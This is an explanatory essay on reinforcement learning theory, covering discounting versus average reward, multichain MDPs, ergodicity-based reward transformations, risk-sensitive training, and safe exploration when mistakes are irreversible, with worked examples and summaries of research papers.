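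The factor 1/(1 − γ) in the identity is the same for every policy. So if we weight states by how often each policy visits them, discounted value and average reward rank policies in the same order for any γ, which seems to make the discount factor irrelevant.

The algebra works for any stationary distribution. To call R the average reward of the policy, we must also assume that an agent following the policy settles into d wherever it starts, which requires the chain to have only one closed class. *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) states this assumption before deriving the identity. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (Light, 2024) makes the stronger assumption that every policy produces an irreducible and aperiodic chain, "to avoid technical complications".

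### A hall with two doors

A simple example shows what goes wrong without the assumption. An agent starts in a hall with two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a room that gives no reward. The agent can't leave either room once it enters.

The agent never returns to the hall, so every stationary distribution gives the hall a weight of zero. The good room gets some weight p and the bad room gets 1 − p. The identity holds for every p, with R = p and J = p/(1 − γ), but the policy doesn't determine p. If a designer sets p = ½, the policies of taking the good door and taking the bad door both score ½/(1 − γ), because the agent makes its only important choice in the hall, which has no weight in the formula.

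The designer can avoid this by using the distribution that the agent reaches from the hall. The good door then scores 1/(1 − γ) and the bad door scores 0. But the weights now depend on the starting state. If the agent picks a door at random, R is an average over runs through the good door and runs through the bad door.

### Is discounting an optimisation problem?

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) uses the identity to argue that engineers should stop using discounted objectives for continuing tasks. In a small problem, some policy has the highest discounted value in every state at once. Large problems require function approximation, which describes policies with a compact formula, such as a neural network, that can't represent every policy. Among the policies it can represent, one may be better than another in some states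 and worse in others, so we have to weight the states to say which is best overall.

One option is to weight states by how likely the agent is to start in them. The 2019 paper rejects this because it overemphasises the start of a long life, and the agent may never see those states again. Weighting states by how often the agent visits them seems more sensible, but by the identity, maximising value under this weighting is the same as maximising average reward, so γ no longer affects the objective.

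Ordinary discounted algorithms don't necessarily maximise average reward. They choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, without averaging over the states the policy will visit. In an example from the 2019 paper, an agent in one state repeatedly chooses between going left for 1 point at once and going right for 2 points on the fifth step. If both routes take five steps to return to the start, going left averages 0.2 points per step and going right averages 0.4. With γ = 0.8, the discounted value at the point of choice is 1.49 for always going left and 1.22 for always going right. Averaged over the five states on each route, the discounted values are 1 and 2, which equal the average rewards divided by 1 − γ. The agent still goes left because it chooses in the state where the 2 points are furthest away.

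The agent goes right if 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, so γ must be above about 0.84. If the routes took 100 steps, γ would have to be above 0.993. Every finite MDP has a critical value of γ above which a discounted optimal policy also maximises average reward. Naik and colleagues argue that this is hard to rely on in practice, because the critical value depends on dynamics that the agent doesn't know and most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

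The title of the 2019 paper is an overstatement. Maximising expected discounted return from a given starting distribution is a well-defined optimisation problem, even with function approximation. The better objection is that it is the wrong problem for a long-lived agent. That objection is convincing for packet routing, where the effects of an early mistake fade. In the hall, however, the starting state is the one that matters, because the agent will never see it again. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for walking through a door, start-state weighting gives the good door a value of 9 and the bad door 0.

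### Average-reward methods since 2019

The same research group later found a way to make discount factors close to 1 easier to use. In *Reward Centering*, Naik and colleagues treat average reward as the goal and γ as a setting of the algorithm. They split a discounted value into three parts:

v(s) = g/(1 − γ) + h(s) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

The term h(s) is the extra reward, compared with the long-run average, that the agent expects from starting in s. In the three-state loop with γ = 0.99, the first part contributes 100 points to every state, while h differs between states by at most 2. The algorithm has to learn the large constant accurately before it can estimate the small differences that should guide its choices. If it subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, the values become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

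In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested centring on larger problems, including simulated robots and Atari games. It helped every algorithm they tried. But unlike in the earlier small experiments, long-term performance still got worse as γ approached 1, though less sharply than without centring.

Centring assumes that the constant is the same in every state. With γ = 0.99, the two rooms beyond the hall have values of 100 and 0, and centring removes all the information about which is better. An agent that subtracts the running average of its own rewards ends up with centred rewards near zero in either room. The 2024 paper states its decomposition for ergodic MDPs. For their tests without resets, Wan and colleagues chose tasks in which the agent can always recover. They cite Hopper, a simulated robot that can't stand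 up after a fall, as an environment where no algorithm can guarantee a good policy.

A similar assumption often replaces discounting in proofs that average-reward algorithms converge. With discounting, each update reduces the largest error in the value estimates to at most γ times what it was. Without it, researchers usually rely on mixing, which means that the chain gradually forgets where it started. Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, describe a classical condition of this kind. For some β > 0 and some distribution ν over states, every state s and action a must satisfy

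p(s′ | s, a) ≥ βν(s′) for every next state s′.

The condition means that, with probability β, the next state is effectively drawn from ν regardless of what the agent does. Each update then multiplies differences between estimates by at most 1 − β, which plays the same role as γ in the discounted case. The rooms beyond the hall violate this condition. An agent in either the good room or the bad room stays there, so the possible next states from the two rooms don't overlap and β would have to be zero.

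Roger and colleagues replace this condition with the weaker assumption that the designer already knows one policy that mixes well over several steps. They penalise the learned policy for deviating from the known one. But the known policy must be able to reach every state from every other, so their method doesn't cover irreversible choices either.

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* does cover them. The best achievable average reward, g*(s), now depends on the state, and the agent has to solve two equations in order. The first is

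g*(s) = max over actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a)g*(s′),

which picks out the actions that keep the best long-run average within reach. In the hall this gives g* = max(1, 0) = 1 and selects the good door. The second equation chooses among the remaining actions by their rewards. If every state has the same g*, the first equation rules nothing out, which is why most algorithms can ignore it.

The new algorithm divides the environment into regions where the agent can move about freely. It learns the best average reward in each region, then works out whether the agent should stay or leave. It must be given the possible transitions in advance. It may also need data from several runs, because an agent that enters a region it can't leave can't learn the rewards in the others. According to the paper, this is the first essentially model-free average-reward method for general multichain MDPs that doesn't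 convert the problem into a discounted one.

Average-reward theory is still less developed than discounted theory, at least for temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating values (*Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning*, 2026). Some newer methods learn whole distributions instead of means, and *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this approach to average reward. However, a distribution of rewards per step would not be enough to detect several closed classes. For example, an agent that earns 1 or 0 on a coin toss at every step has the same distribution as one that enters one of the two rooms at random.

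### Discounting as a chance of survival

We can also read γ as the probability that the agent survives each step. Suppose an agent collects its first reward for certain, and after each reward the run continues with probability γ. It then collects the t-th reward with probability γᵗ⁻¹, so its expected total is

E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + γ²E[r₃] + …,

which is the expected discounted return. The agent collects 1/(1 − γ) rewards on average, or 100 if γ = 0.99. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, compare this with biology, where an animal's risk of death reduces the value of its future offspring.

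On this reading, every discounted problem contains an absorbing state, the end of the run. Adding that state to the hall example leaves a single closed class, since the agent eventually reaches it from either room. The time average of reward is then zero in almost every run, and the ensemble average also tends to zero. The two doors still differ in the total reward the agent can expect before the run ends.

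The chance of reaching this absorbing state is 1 − γ whatever the agent does. If different actions carry different risks, the transition probabilities have to include those risks. If the agent survives an action with probability q, the future rewards from that action are then multiplied by γq.

Using a single γ also means assuming that the hazard is the same in every run. Suppose half of all environments have a 10% chance of ending the run at each step, and the other half have a 1% chance. An agent in a randomly chosen environment has a 94.5% chance of surviving the first step. But an agent that has already survived 50 steps is almost certainly in one of the safer environments, and has a 98.9% chance of surviving the next step. No constant γ matches these averaged survival probabilities, although each environment has a constant γ. Tannira and Bettencourt show that if hazard rates follow a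 gamma distribution, averaging over them gives a hyperbolic discount function, in which the discount rate falls with delay. Psychologists often fit functions of this kind to people's choices.

### Discounting without any risk

Adamou, Berman and colleagues (2019), in *Microfoundations of Discounting*, derive the same hyperbolic function without any risk of death or non-payment. Their decision maker chooses between a smaller payment after a time H and a larger one after a further delay D, and takes whichever makes wealth grow faster. Which payment that is depends on whether wealth grows additively or compounds, and on when the next choice arrives.

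| Next choice arrives | Wealth | What the decision maker compares | Weight on the later payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a fixed time | Adds | Amounts | 1 (no discounting) |
| At a fixed time | Compounds at rate r | Amounts after reinvestment | e^(−rD) |
| With the chosen payment | Adds | Money per unit of time | 1/(1 + D/H) |
| With the chosen payment | Compounds at rate r | Growth rates of wealth | About e^(−rD)/(1 + D/H) for small payments |

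A freelancer who can start a new project as soon as the last one pays is in the third situation. Offered $1,000 after one month or $1,500 after two, she should take the first, which pays $1,000 a month instead of $750. If both payments came two months later, she should take the second, which would pay $375 a month instead of $333. She follows the same rule both times, choosing the higher monthly income, although economists often attribute such reversals to impatience or bias.

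With compounding, the choice can also depend on wealth. Adamou and colleagues compare a payment of $1,000 after one year with a payment of $2,500 after two, at an interest rate of 3%. The earlier payment makes wealth grow faster for someone with $500, while the later one does so for someone with $5,500.

Baumann and colleagues leave open how to connect this work with discounting in reinforcement learning. When rewards add, money per unit of time is the average reward of an agent that repeats the same choice, so an average-reward agent will appear to discount hyperbolically. The argument for exponential discounting assumes that rewards are reinvested. An agent that earns points in a game usually can't invest them at interest, so the argument gives no reason to discount its rewards.

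The growth-rate account's main weakness is that it treats each choice as if it will recur forever. As the earlier payment gets closer, its growth rate goes to infinity, and Adamou and colleagues concede that the model is then unrealistic. The account also leaves out uncertainty. Tannira and Bettencourt include it by letting a resource grow at a mean rate m with volatility σ. For an agent with risk aversion η, the value of waiting grows at m − ησ²/2. With m = 5% and σ = 20%, that is 5% for a risk-neutral agent and 3% for one with logarithmic utility. If both discount at 4% a year, only the risk-neutral agent should wait.

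### The delivery robot, trip by trip

The delivery robot can take a hazardous direct route or a safe one. A direct trip earns 90 points if the robot survives, or 89.1 on average, and a safe trip earns 80. If the robot has to use the same route for every trip, the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips.

A robot that can switch routes does better than one that must commit to a single route. Let V be the expected reward from later trips if the robot survives this one. The direct route is worth 0.99 × (90 + V) and the safe route 80 + V, so the safe route is better when V is above 910. The best plan is therefore to take the safe route until 11 trips remain, then the direct route for the rest.

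| Trips | Always direct | Always safe | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 80 | 89 |
| 10 | 852 | 800 | 852 |
| 22 | 1,767 | 1,760 | 1,813 |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 | 1,893 |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 | 8,053 |

With an endless series of trips and a discount factor of γ per trip, the direct route is worth 89.1/(1 − 0.99γ) and the safe route is worth 80/(1 − γ). The safe route is better when γ is above 91/99, or about 0.92. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore protects itself from destruction if it gives enough weight to later trips.

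These thresholds assume that the robot makes the same number of trips by either route, as it would if it received one order a day. If it can start the next delivery as soon as it finishes the last, the direct route has the further advantage of taking 10 time steps instead of 20. The safe route then catches up only after about 1,900 steps. If we count each trip's points when the trip ends, γ has to be above about 0.9992 per step for the robot to prefer the safe route, so a robot trained with γ = 0.999 would still take the direct one. A designer who chose γ for computational convenience could therefore get a reckless robot despite having judged the risk correctly.

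The designer also can't represent the danger by lowering γ. Suppose the model leaves out destruction and uses γ = 0.99 per trip to stand for the 1% risk. The direct route then scores 90/0.01 = 9,000 and the safe route 80/0.01 = 8,000. The direct route scores higher because the model applies the risk to both routes.

Average reward gives the right answer here without a choice of γ, since the direct route averages zero in the long run and the safe route averages 80 points a trip. But it can't distinguish between the routes if neither is perfectly safe. If the safe route had a one-in-100,000 chance of destruction per trip, both routes would have an average reward of zero, although the expected total would be 8,910 points for the direct route and about 8 million for the safe one. A stricter criterion called bias-optimality breaks such ties by also counting the rewards that come before the process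 settles into its long-run behavior. One of the algorithms in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* is designed to come close to bias-optimality.

### Why a longer horizon doesn't help with compounding

Looking further ahead makes the robot more careful, but it does not make a player more careful in the coin toss that multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.6. Staking a fraction f of wealth each round multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.05f, so the advantage of staking everything grows with the horizon.

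Discounting doesn't change the ranking. The expected discounted gain, as a multiple of initial wealth, is

0.05f/(1 − γ(1 + 0.05f))

as long as the denominator is positive, and it too rises with f. With γ = 0.9, staking a quarter of wealth gives 0.14 and staking everything gives 0.91. If γ is at least 1/1.05, or about 0.952, the expected discounted gain from staking everything is infinite.

Average reward doesn't solve the problem either, because the expected gain per round is highest at the full stake for every finite number of rounds and tends to infinity for any positive stake. If we instead follow a single run to its limit before taking an expectation, the average gain per round in almost every run tends to zero for a player that stakes everything, but grows without limit for one that stakes a quarter. In a finite MDP with bounded rewards, averaging over time first or over runs first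 gives the same number, but when wealth compounds, which stake looks better depends on the order.

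## Training methods for rewards that are not ergodic

A learning algorithm estimates expected value from a limited number of training runs, so it might miss the rare wins that make a full stake look attractive in the coin toss. Baumann and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The agent chose what fraction of its wealth to stake each round, and its reward was the change in wealth. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each, starting from 100 points, and the median run ended with 0.00025 points.

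That is a loss of about 1.3% a round, compared with 5.1% for an agent that stakes everything. PPO learned not to stake everything, but it still staked too much. Baumann and colleagues attribute this to a few training episodes that happened to bring very high returns, which taught the agent to value large stakes.

PPO also did badly at maximising expected wealth. Its mean wealth was 115 points over the 100 runs, and about 48,000 when Baumann and colleagues ran the policy a million times. A player who always stakes a quarter of their wealth, the Kelly fraction, has an expected wealth of about 25 million. Even a million runs can miss rare wins, so the policy's true mean may be higher than 48,000. Still, the experiment doesn't clearly show an agent succeeding at the wrong objective. PPO did badly partly because it's hard to learn from rewards when a tiny share of runs accounts for most of the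 average.

Researchers have since proposed three remedies: transforming the reward, adding a growth rate to the objective, and repeating the choice within each training episode.

### Learning a transformation from data

If the designer knows that gains multiply, the agent can train on changes in the logarithm of wealth. Baumann and colleagues estimate a suitable transformation from data so that the designer doesn't need this knowledge.

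Let R be the return so far, which in the coin toss is current wealth. They look for a function h such that the random changes in h(R) have the same typical size at every R. This is Lawson's condition f′ = β/b, with the size of the shocks measured instead of known. The procedure has two steps:

1. Record a run, plot the logarithm of the squared next change in R against R, and fit a smooth curve through the points. Exponentiating the curve gives m(R), the mean squared change at each level of R.
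2. Integrate 1/√m(R) to get h(R).

The agent then trains on h(Rₜ) − h(Rₜ₋₁). Baumann and colleagues use the mean squared change instead of the variance because the variance would also require estimating the average change at each R.

In the coin toss at full stake, R changes by 0.5R or −0.4R, so m(R) = ½(0.25 + 0.16)R² = 0.205R². Then 1/√m(R) is proportional to 1/R, and its integral is proportional to ln R. With enough data, the procedure recovers the logarithm.

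| PPO's reward | Median after 1,000 rounds (start = 100) | Mean of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in learned h | 17,517 | 956,884 |
| *Fixed stake of ¼, calculated* | *about 50,000* | *about 25 million (expected value)* |

The learned transformation did better than the logarithm here, probably by luck, since the logarithm is exactly right for this game and results vary between training runs. Some agents trained on transformed rewards stop betting altogether.

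For other tasks, Baumann and colleagues combined the method with REINFORCE, an algorithm that plays a whole episode before updating its policy. They refitted h after each episode and rewarded the agent with the average change in h(R). They tested it on cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and reacher, where it moves a jointed arm to a target. To measure robustness, they changed the tasks after training. With a pole twice as long and episodes of 200 steps instead of 100, the new method did slightly better than ordinary REINFORCE. With one link of the arm 50% longer, ordinary REINFORCE earned close to the minimum reward, while the new method still worked. Each result comes from five runs.

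Ergodicity may not explain these gains. Cart-pole gives one point for every step the pole stays up, so every change in R is the same size and h is a straight line. The average change in h(R) is then the same whether the pole stays up for 10 steps or 100, so the agent would have nothing to learn from. Since the agent did learn, the code probably differs from the formula. The paper's pseudocode also integrates a different expression from the one in its text.

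Refitting h for every policy also distorts the agent's score, because the formula scales h so that its changes always have a typical size of 1. The score then measures growth relative to fluctuations. In the coin toss, it would be 0.055 for a stake of 25%, 0.088 for 10% and 0.108 for 1%, so the agent would learn to bet almost nothing. Baumann and colleagues avoid this in their coin-toss experiment by fitting h only once, at full stake.

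The method also can't make rewards ergodic when there are several closed classes. In the two-room example, the return rises at every step in one room and never changes in the other, and no increasing function of the return makes those two runs grow at the same rate.

### Adding a growth rate to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the usual discounted objective and add the policy's growth rate G. The agent maximises

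(1 − λ) × E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] + λG,

where the weight λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and at λ = 1 only growth counts. The first term is in points and the second is a rate per step, so a suitable λ depends on the scale of the rewards, and the designer has to find it by trial and error.

The agent doesn't know G, so it estimates it from a sliding window of N consecutive rewards. If they add up to S, the estimate is

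Ĝ = sign(S) × |S|^(1/N).

Sheng and Baumann call this a modified geometric mean, but it isn't a growth rate. If wealth goes from 100 to 150 to 225, the geometric mean of the growth factors is 1.5, while Ĝ is √125, or about 11. Starting from 10,000, the same two 50% gains would give a Ĝ of about 112.

It can still steer an agent toward a better policy. In the coin toss with N = 2, a head and a tail together increase wealth if the stake is below half of wealth and reduce it if the stake is above half. For a given starting wealth, the average of Ĝ over the four possible results is highest when the stake is about a third of wealth. At that stake, wealth in a typical run grows by nearly 0.6% a round. Baumann and colleagues (2026) report that the method learned a winning policy for the coin toss with λ = 1.

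But taking a root shrinks large losses as well as large gains. With N = 2, a loss of 100 counts as −10 and a loss of 36 counts as −6. An agent that maximises the average of Ĝ would therefore prefer an even chance of losing 100 or losing nothing to a sure loss of 36, which is a bad trait in an agent meant to avoid ruin.

Sheng and Baumann compared their method with multi-step Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from several rewards at a time. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, they used N = 2, and every non-zero λ they tried did better than λ = 0. In cart-pole, they used N = 5, and most non-zero values did better. The mean reward rose along with the median, which suggests that the extra term simply made learning easier. An agent that gave up expected reward for better typical runs would have had a lower mean. Neither task has compounding rewards. The theory behind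 the method also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out permanent failure.

### Repeating the choice within an episode

In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) use temporal training, in which the agent faces the same choice many times in one episode and its wealth carries over from round to round. The method changes neither the reward nor the objective.

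In the simplest test by Verbruggen and colleagues, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2. A risky action halves it with probability p and doubles it otherwise. An agent that maximises expected wealth should switch to the safe action when p rises above (2 − 1.2)/(2 − 0.5) ≈ 0.53. An agent that maximises growth should switch at (ln 2 − ln 1.2)/(ln 2 − ln 0.5) ≈ 0.37. The researchers trained 40 agents for each setting, using a small neural network to estimate the value of each action. Agents that made one choice per episode switched near 0.53, and the switching point moved towards 0.37 as the number of choices per episode increased.

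They also let agents choose what fraction of their wealth to stake on a bet that either triples the stake or leaves 20% of it. If the two outcomes are equally likely, staking everything maximizes expected wealth, while the Kelly stake is 37.5%. Agents learned something close to all-or-nothing betting with one round per episode, but came close to the Kelly stake with up to 20 rounds.

This is surprising, because the reward in the betting experiment is still final wealth minus initial wealth, and its expected value is highest at full stake for any number of rounds. The likely explanation is a shortage of data. Staking everything for 20 rounds multiplies expected wealth by 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000, but 64% of this comes from runs with at least 19 wins, which happen once in 50,000 runs. An agent that always staked everything would see about two such runs in 100,000 training episodes. Verbruggen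 and colleagues also say that typical outcomes dominate the agent's experience.

If that is right, temporal training works because the agent fails to estimate its own objective, and with much more data it might go back to staking everything. Repetition doesn't reliably make agents cautious either, since an agent trained with PPO still learned to stake too much in the repeated coin toss.

The loss function may also have helped in the simpler test. Verbruggen and colleagues used smooth L1 loss, which penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square. This shifts estimates from the mean towards the median, which grows at the rate of a typical run when wealth compounds.

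### Is a learned transformation just a utility function?

Researchers were transforming returns long before anyone connected this to ergodicity. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced risk-sensitive Markov decision processes in 1972, with an objective that is usually written as

(1/β) ln E[e^(βR)],

where R is the total return. For small β, this is approximately the mean of R plus β/2 times its variance. A negative β makes the agent risk-averse and a positive β makes it risk-seeking. The designer chooses β to express an attitude to risk.

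In their 2023 paper, Baumann and colleagues instead show that the exponential transformation would make returns ergodic if they grow like the logarithm of time, as when a robot arm moves quickly towards a target and then slows down for the final adjustments. Wealth in the coin toss grows or shrinks exponentially, so the transformation doesn't suit it. When they tried it there, agents with a negative β never bet, and a positive β produced numbers too large for the computer. Never betting is close to what exponential utility recommends. With β = −1, the best stake is ln(1.25)/0.9, or about a quarter of a point, whether the agent has 100 points or a million.

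A learned transformation also gives the agent a utility function. Over a run of T steps, the transformed rewards add up to

[h(R₁) − h(R₀)] + [h(R₂) − h(R₁)] + … + [h(R_T) − h(R_T₋₁)] = h(R_T) − h(R₀),

because everything in between cancels out. An agent that maximises the expected value of this sum is maximising the expected utility of its final return, with utility function h.

Here h comes from the environment, as it does under the growth rule, rather than from the agent's tastes. A procedure that suggests a function is useful for a machine, which has no tastes to discover. But the data only show how returns fluctuate. The designer still has to decide whether growth along a single run is the right goal, and someone who pools the earnings of a thousand robots might reasonably decide it isn't. If the agent also refits h after every episode, its utility function changes as it learns, so it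 no longer has a fixed objective.

Discounting also complicates risk-sensitive methods. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026), the best policy may choose different actions in the same state at different times. This is because discounting shrinks later rewards, which makes the agent less cautious about them. After t steps, the agent behaves as if its risk parameter were βγᵗ. With γ = 0.99, less than 1% of β is left after 500 steps, so an agent designed to be cautious becomes almost risk-neutral.

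### Larger agents and language models

Risk-sensitive methods are starting to work on harder problems. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) say that unstable updates had limited earlier methods of this kind to simple tasks. Their algorithm avoids representing the exponential values directly, and it reliably learned risk-sensitive policies in simulated robot tasks with added hazards.

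Baumann and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that researchers have tried the three ergodicity remedies only in fairly simple environments, and that there is no principled way to measure how far a task is from being ergodic. Without such a measure, papers can classify the same task differently. The 2023 paper calls cart-pole's rewards non-ergodic because the episode ends when the pole falls, while Sheng and Baumann call them relatively ergodic. It's also hard to say whether a better benchmark score has anything to do with ergodicity.

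In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained five language models on mathematics problems using exponential utility with a positive β, to encourage risk-taking. If a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, ordinary training gives a correct answer to the harder problem nine times as much credit as a correct answer to the easier one. Training with β = 2 gives it about 37 times as much. The models became more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, and their success rate on a single attempt stayed the same or improved.

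Seeking risk makes sense here because the attempts are parallel runs. A user can generate many answers, keep a correct one and discard the rest, so a rare success is valuable and a failure does little harm. An agent managing one bankroll can't discard its losses in this way.

In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested five language models from early 2026 on a task of that kind. The models bet on matches through a season of English Premier League football, and the reward was the change in log wealth. Each model played the season five times and lost money on average, from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Six of the 25 runs ended with no money. In seven runs, the model wrote code to calculate the Kelly stake but never used it.

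The losses came mainly from poor forecasting. Kelly betting makes money only if the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than the bookmaker's, and all five models' probabilities were further away. Their best strategy was therefore to bet as little as the rules allowed, which GPT-5.4 worked out partway through the season in one run. KellyBench includes earlier seasons for training, but Grady and colleagues only evaluated existing models. No published work seems to have trained a language model on a growth objective.

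Although the reward is based on log wealth, Grady and colleagues compare the models by their average monetary return over five runs, which is an ensemble average. This average counts a ruined run as a 100% loss. In log wealth, a single ruined run would make a model's average score minus infinity, and three of the five models had at least one ruined run.

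## Exploration when some mistakes cannot be undone

In the coin-toss experiments, agents got their starting wealth back before every training episode. But an agent that learns while deployed may have only one run. It has to try actions whose effects it doesn't know, and one bad result can end the run.

Researchers usually judge such a learner by its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with a reference policy, often the best policy for the environment. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the loss per step tends to zero. A regret of √T, for example, is 1,000 points over a million steps, or a thousandth of a point per step. Almost all proofs of sublinear regret assume that the learner can recover from any mistake.

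### How proofs make every error recoverable

One way is to assume a communicating MDP, which has no traps. A learner that enters a bad region can always leave, and loses only the reward it would have earned in the meantime, so it is reasonable for it to be optimistic about the unknown. The R-MAX algorithm, for instance, adds a bonus equal to the highest possible reward to every action whose effects it doesn't know well, and so keeps trying those actions until it has learned their effects.

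Moldovan and Abbeel criticized this assumption early on, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Like many reinforcement learning researchers, they call it "ergodicity", though it concerns which states an agent can reach, not whether two averages agree. They object that researchers present it as "a harmless technical assumption" when most physical systems would break before exploring much. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover on its own.

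Another way is to reset the agent at regular intervals. Suppose a learner has 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each. If it ruins the first episode and then avoids that mistake, it loses 100 steps out of 100,000. Resets turn one long run into something like an ensemble of parallel runs, so the learner can ruin a few of them and still do well overall.

Researchers can also measure regret from the agent's current state onward. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a version for learning in episodes that treats damage from earlier episodes as given. An agent that has wrecked a spaceship then has no further regret, because no policy could do better with the wreck. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to do well by this measure in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

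A bandit problem is a simpler task in which actions don't affect later situations. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that the usual assumption of bounded rewards plays the same role there, because it means no single choice can lose more than a fixed amount of reward.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show that some such assumption is necessary. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

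Suppose Heaven gives reward 1 and Hell gives reward 0 on every step from the second onward, and the agent takes action 1 with probability p. If action 1 leads to Heaven, the agent's expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)(T − 1). If action 1 leads to Hell, it is p(T − 1). These add up to T − 1, so for any p, expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2 in at least one of the two worlds, and therefore grows linearly with T there. No algorithm can avoid this, because the agent has to choose before it learns anything.

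This is the hall with two doors from the discussion of discounting, except that the agent doesn't know which door is which. If a thousand agents faced the doors, one could try a door and the rest could then choose correctly, but a single agent can only find out by making a choice it can't undo.

### Optimal from inside a trap

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, looked for a standard that an agent could meet without any assumption about recovery. Their agent may face any environment that a computer could simulate, and they restrict the proofs to deterministic ones. Write hₜ for everything the agent has seen and done before step t. The value V^π(hₜ) is the discounted reward that policy π earns from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V*(hₜ) is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if,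 in every environment in the class,

V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞.

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over the first T steps tends to zero as T grows. Such an agent can keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time they take up tends to zero.

The agent's value and the best policy's value are both calculated from the agent's own history. An agent in Hell has a value of 0, and so does the best policy available there, so the difference is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

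Even so, the strong version is difficult to satisfy. Suppose pressing "up" gives a reward of ½ and pressing "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down" presses. But in a second environment, a long enough run of "down" presses after that point unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The two environments look identical to the agent, so it never discovers this reward. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for any computable discount function.

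An agent can avoid this problem by exploring at random. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, the probability tends to zero but the agent still explores infinitely often. This rule isn't enough for every environment, because some opportunities might appear only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the expected number of times the agent explores at those steps is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, solved the problem with an agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, provided it doesn't become more and more farsighted.

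### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter then proved, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), that if the true environment satisfies a "No Heaven" assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability one, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. This makes strong asymptotic optimality dangerous, because one such event is the agent's destruction.

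The No Heaven assumption is that the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't come to expect near-maximum rewards for almost all of the future it cares about. Without this assumption, an agent might have nothing left to gain from exploring.

The main step in the proof shows that the agent must try everything. Consider a plan such as pressing a red button ten times in a row, starting when a light is on. Suppose the light comes on infinitely often, but the agent completes the plan only three times in its life. Now consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the agent completes the plan a fourth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. Because the agent never completes the plan a fourth time, its experience would be the same in both environments.

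In the second environment, whenever the agent has pressed the button nine times and could press it a tenth, the best available value is 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value is clearly lower. If this situation keeps recurring, the gap never closes and the agent isn't asymptotically optimal there. Induction on the length of the plan shows that it does keep recurring. With a one-press plan, the agent is one step from completion every time the light comes on. With a ten-press plan, the result for nine presses shows that the agent reaches nine infinitely often. So the agent can't stop after three completions, or after any other number.

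If each attempt at such a plan has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1%, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, where the event either happens or is no longer accessible in a positive fraction of steps. They note that researchers already knew that low-regret algorithms designed for communicating MDPs fall into traps. Asymptotic optimality requires much less, since the agent only has to do as well as possible from wherever it ends up, but it leads to the same danger.

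### What "destroyed or incapacitated" means

Cohen and colleagues don't commit to one definition of destruction. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. The theorem holds under either definition because it covers any event.

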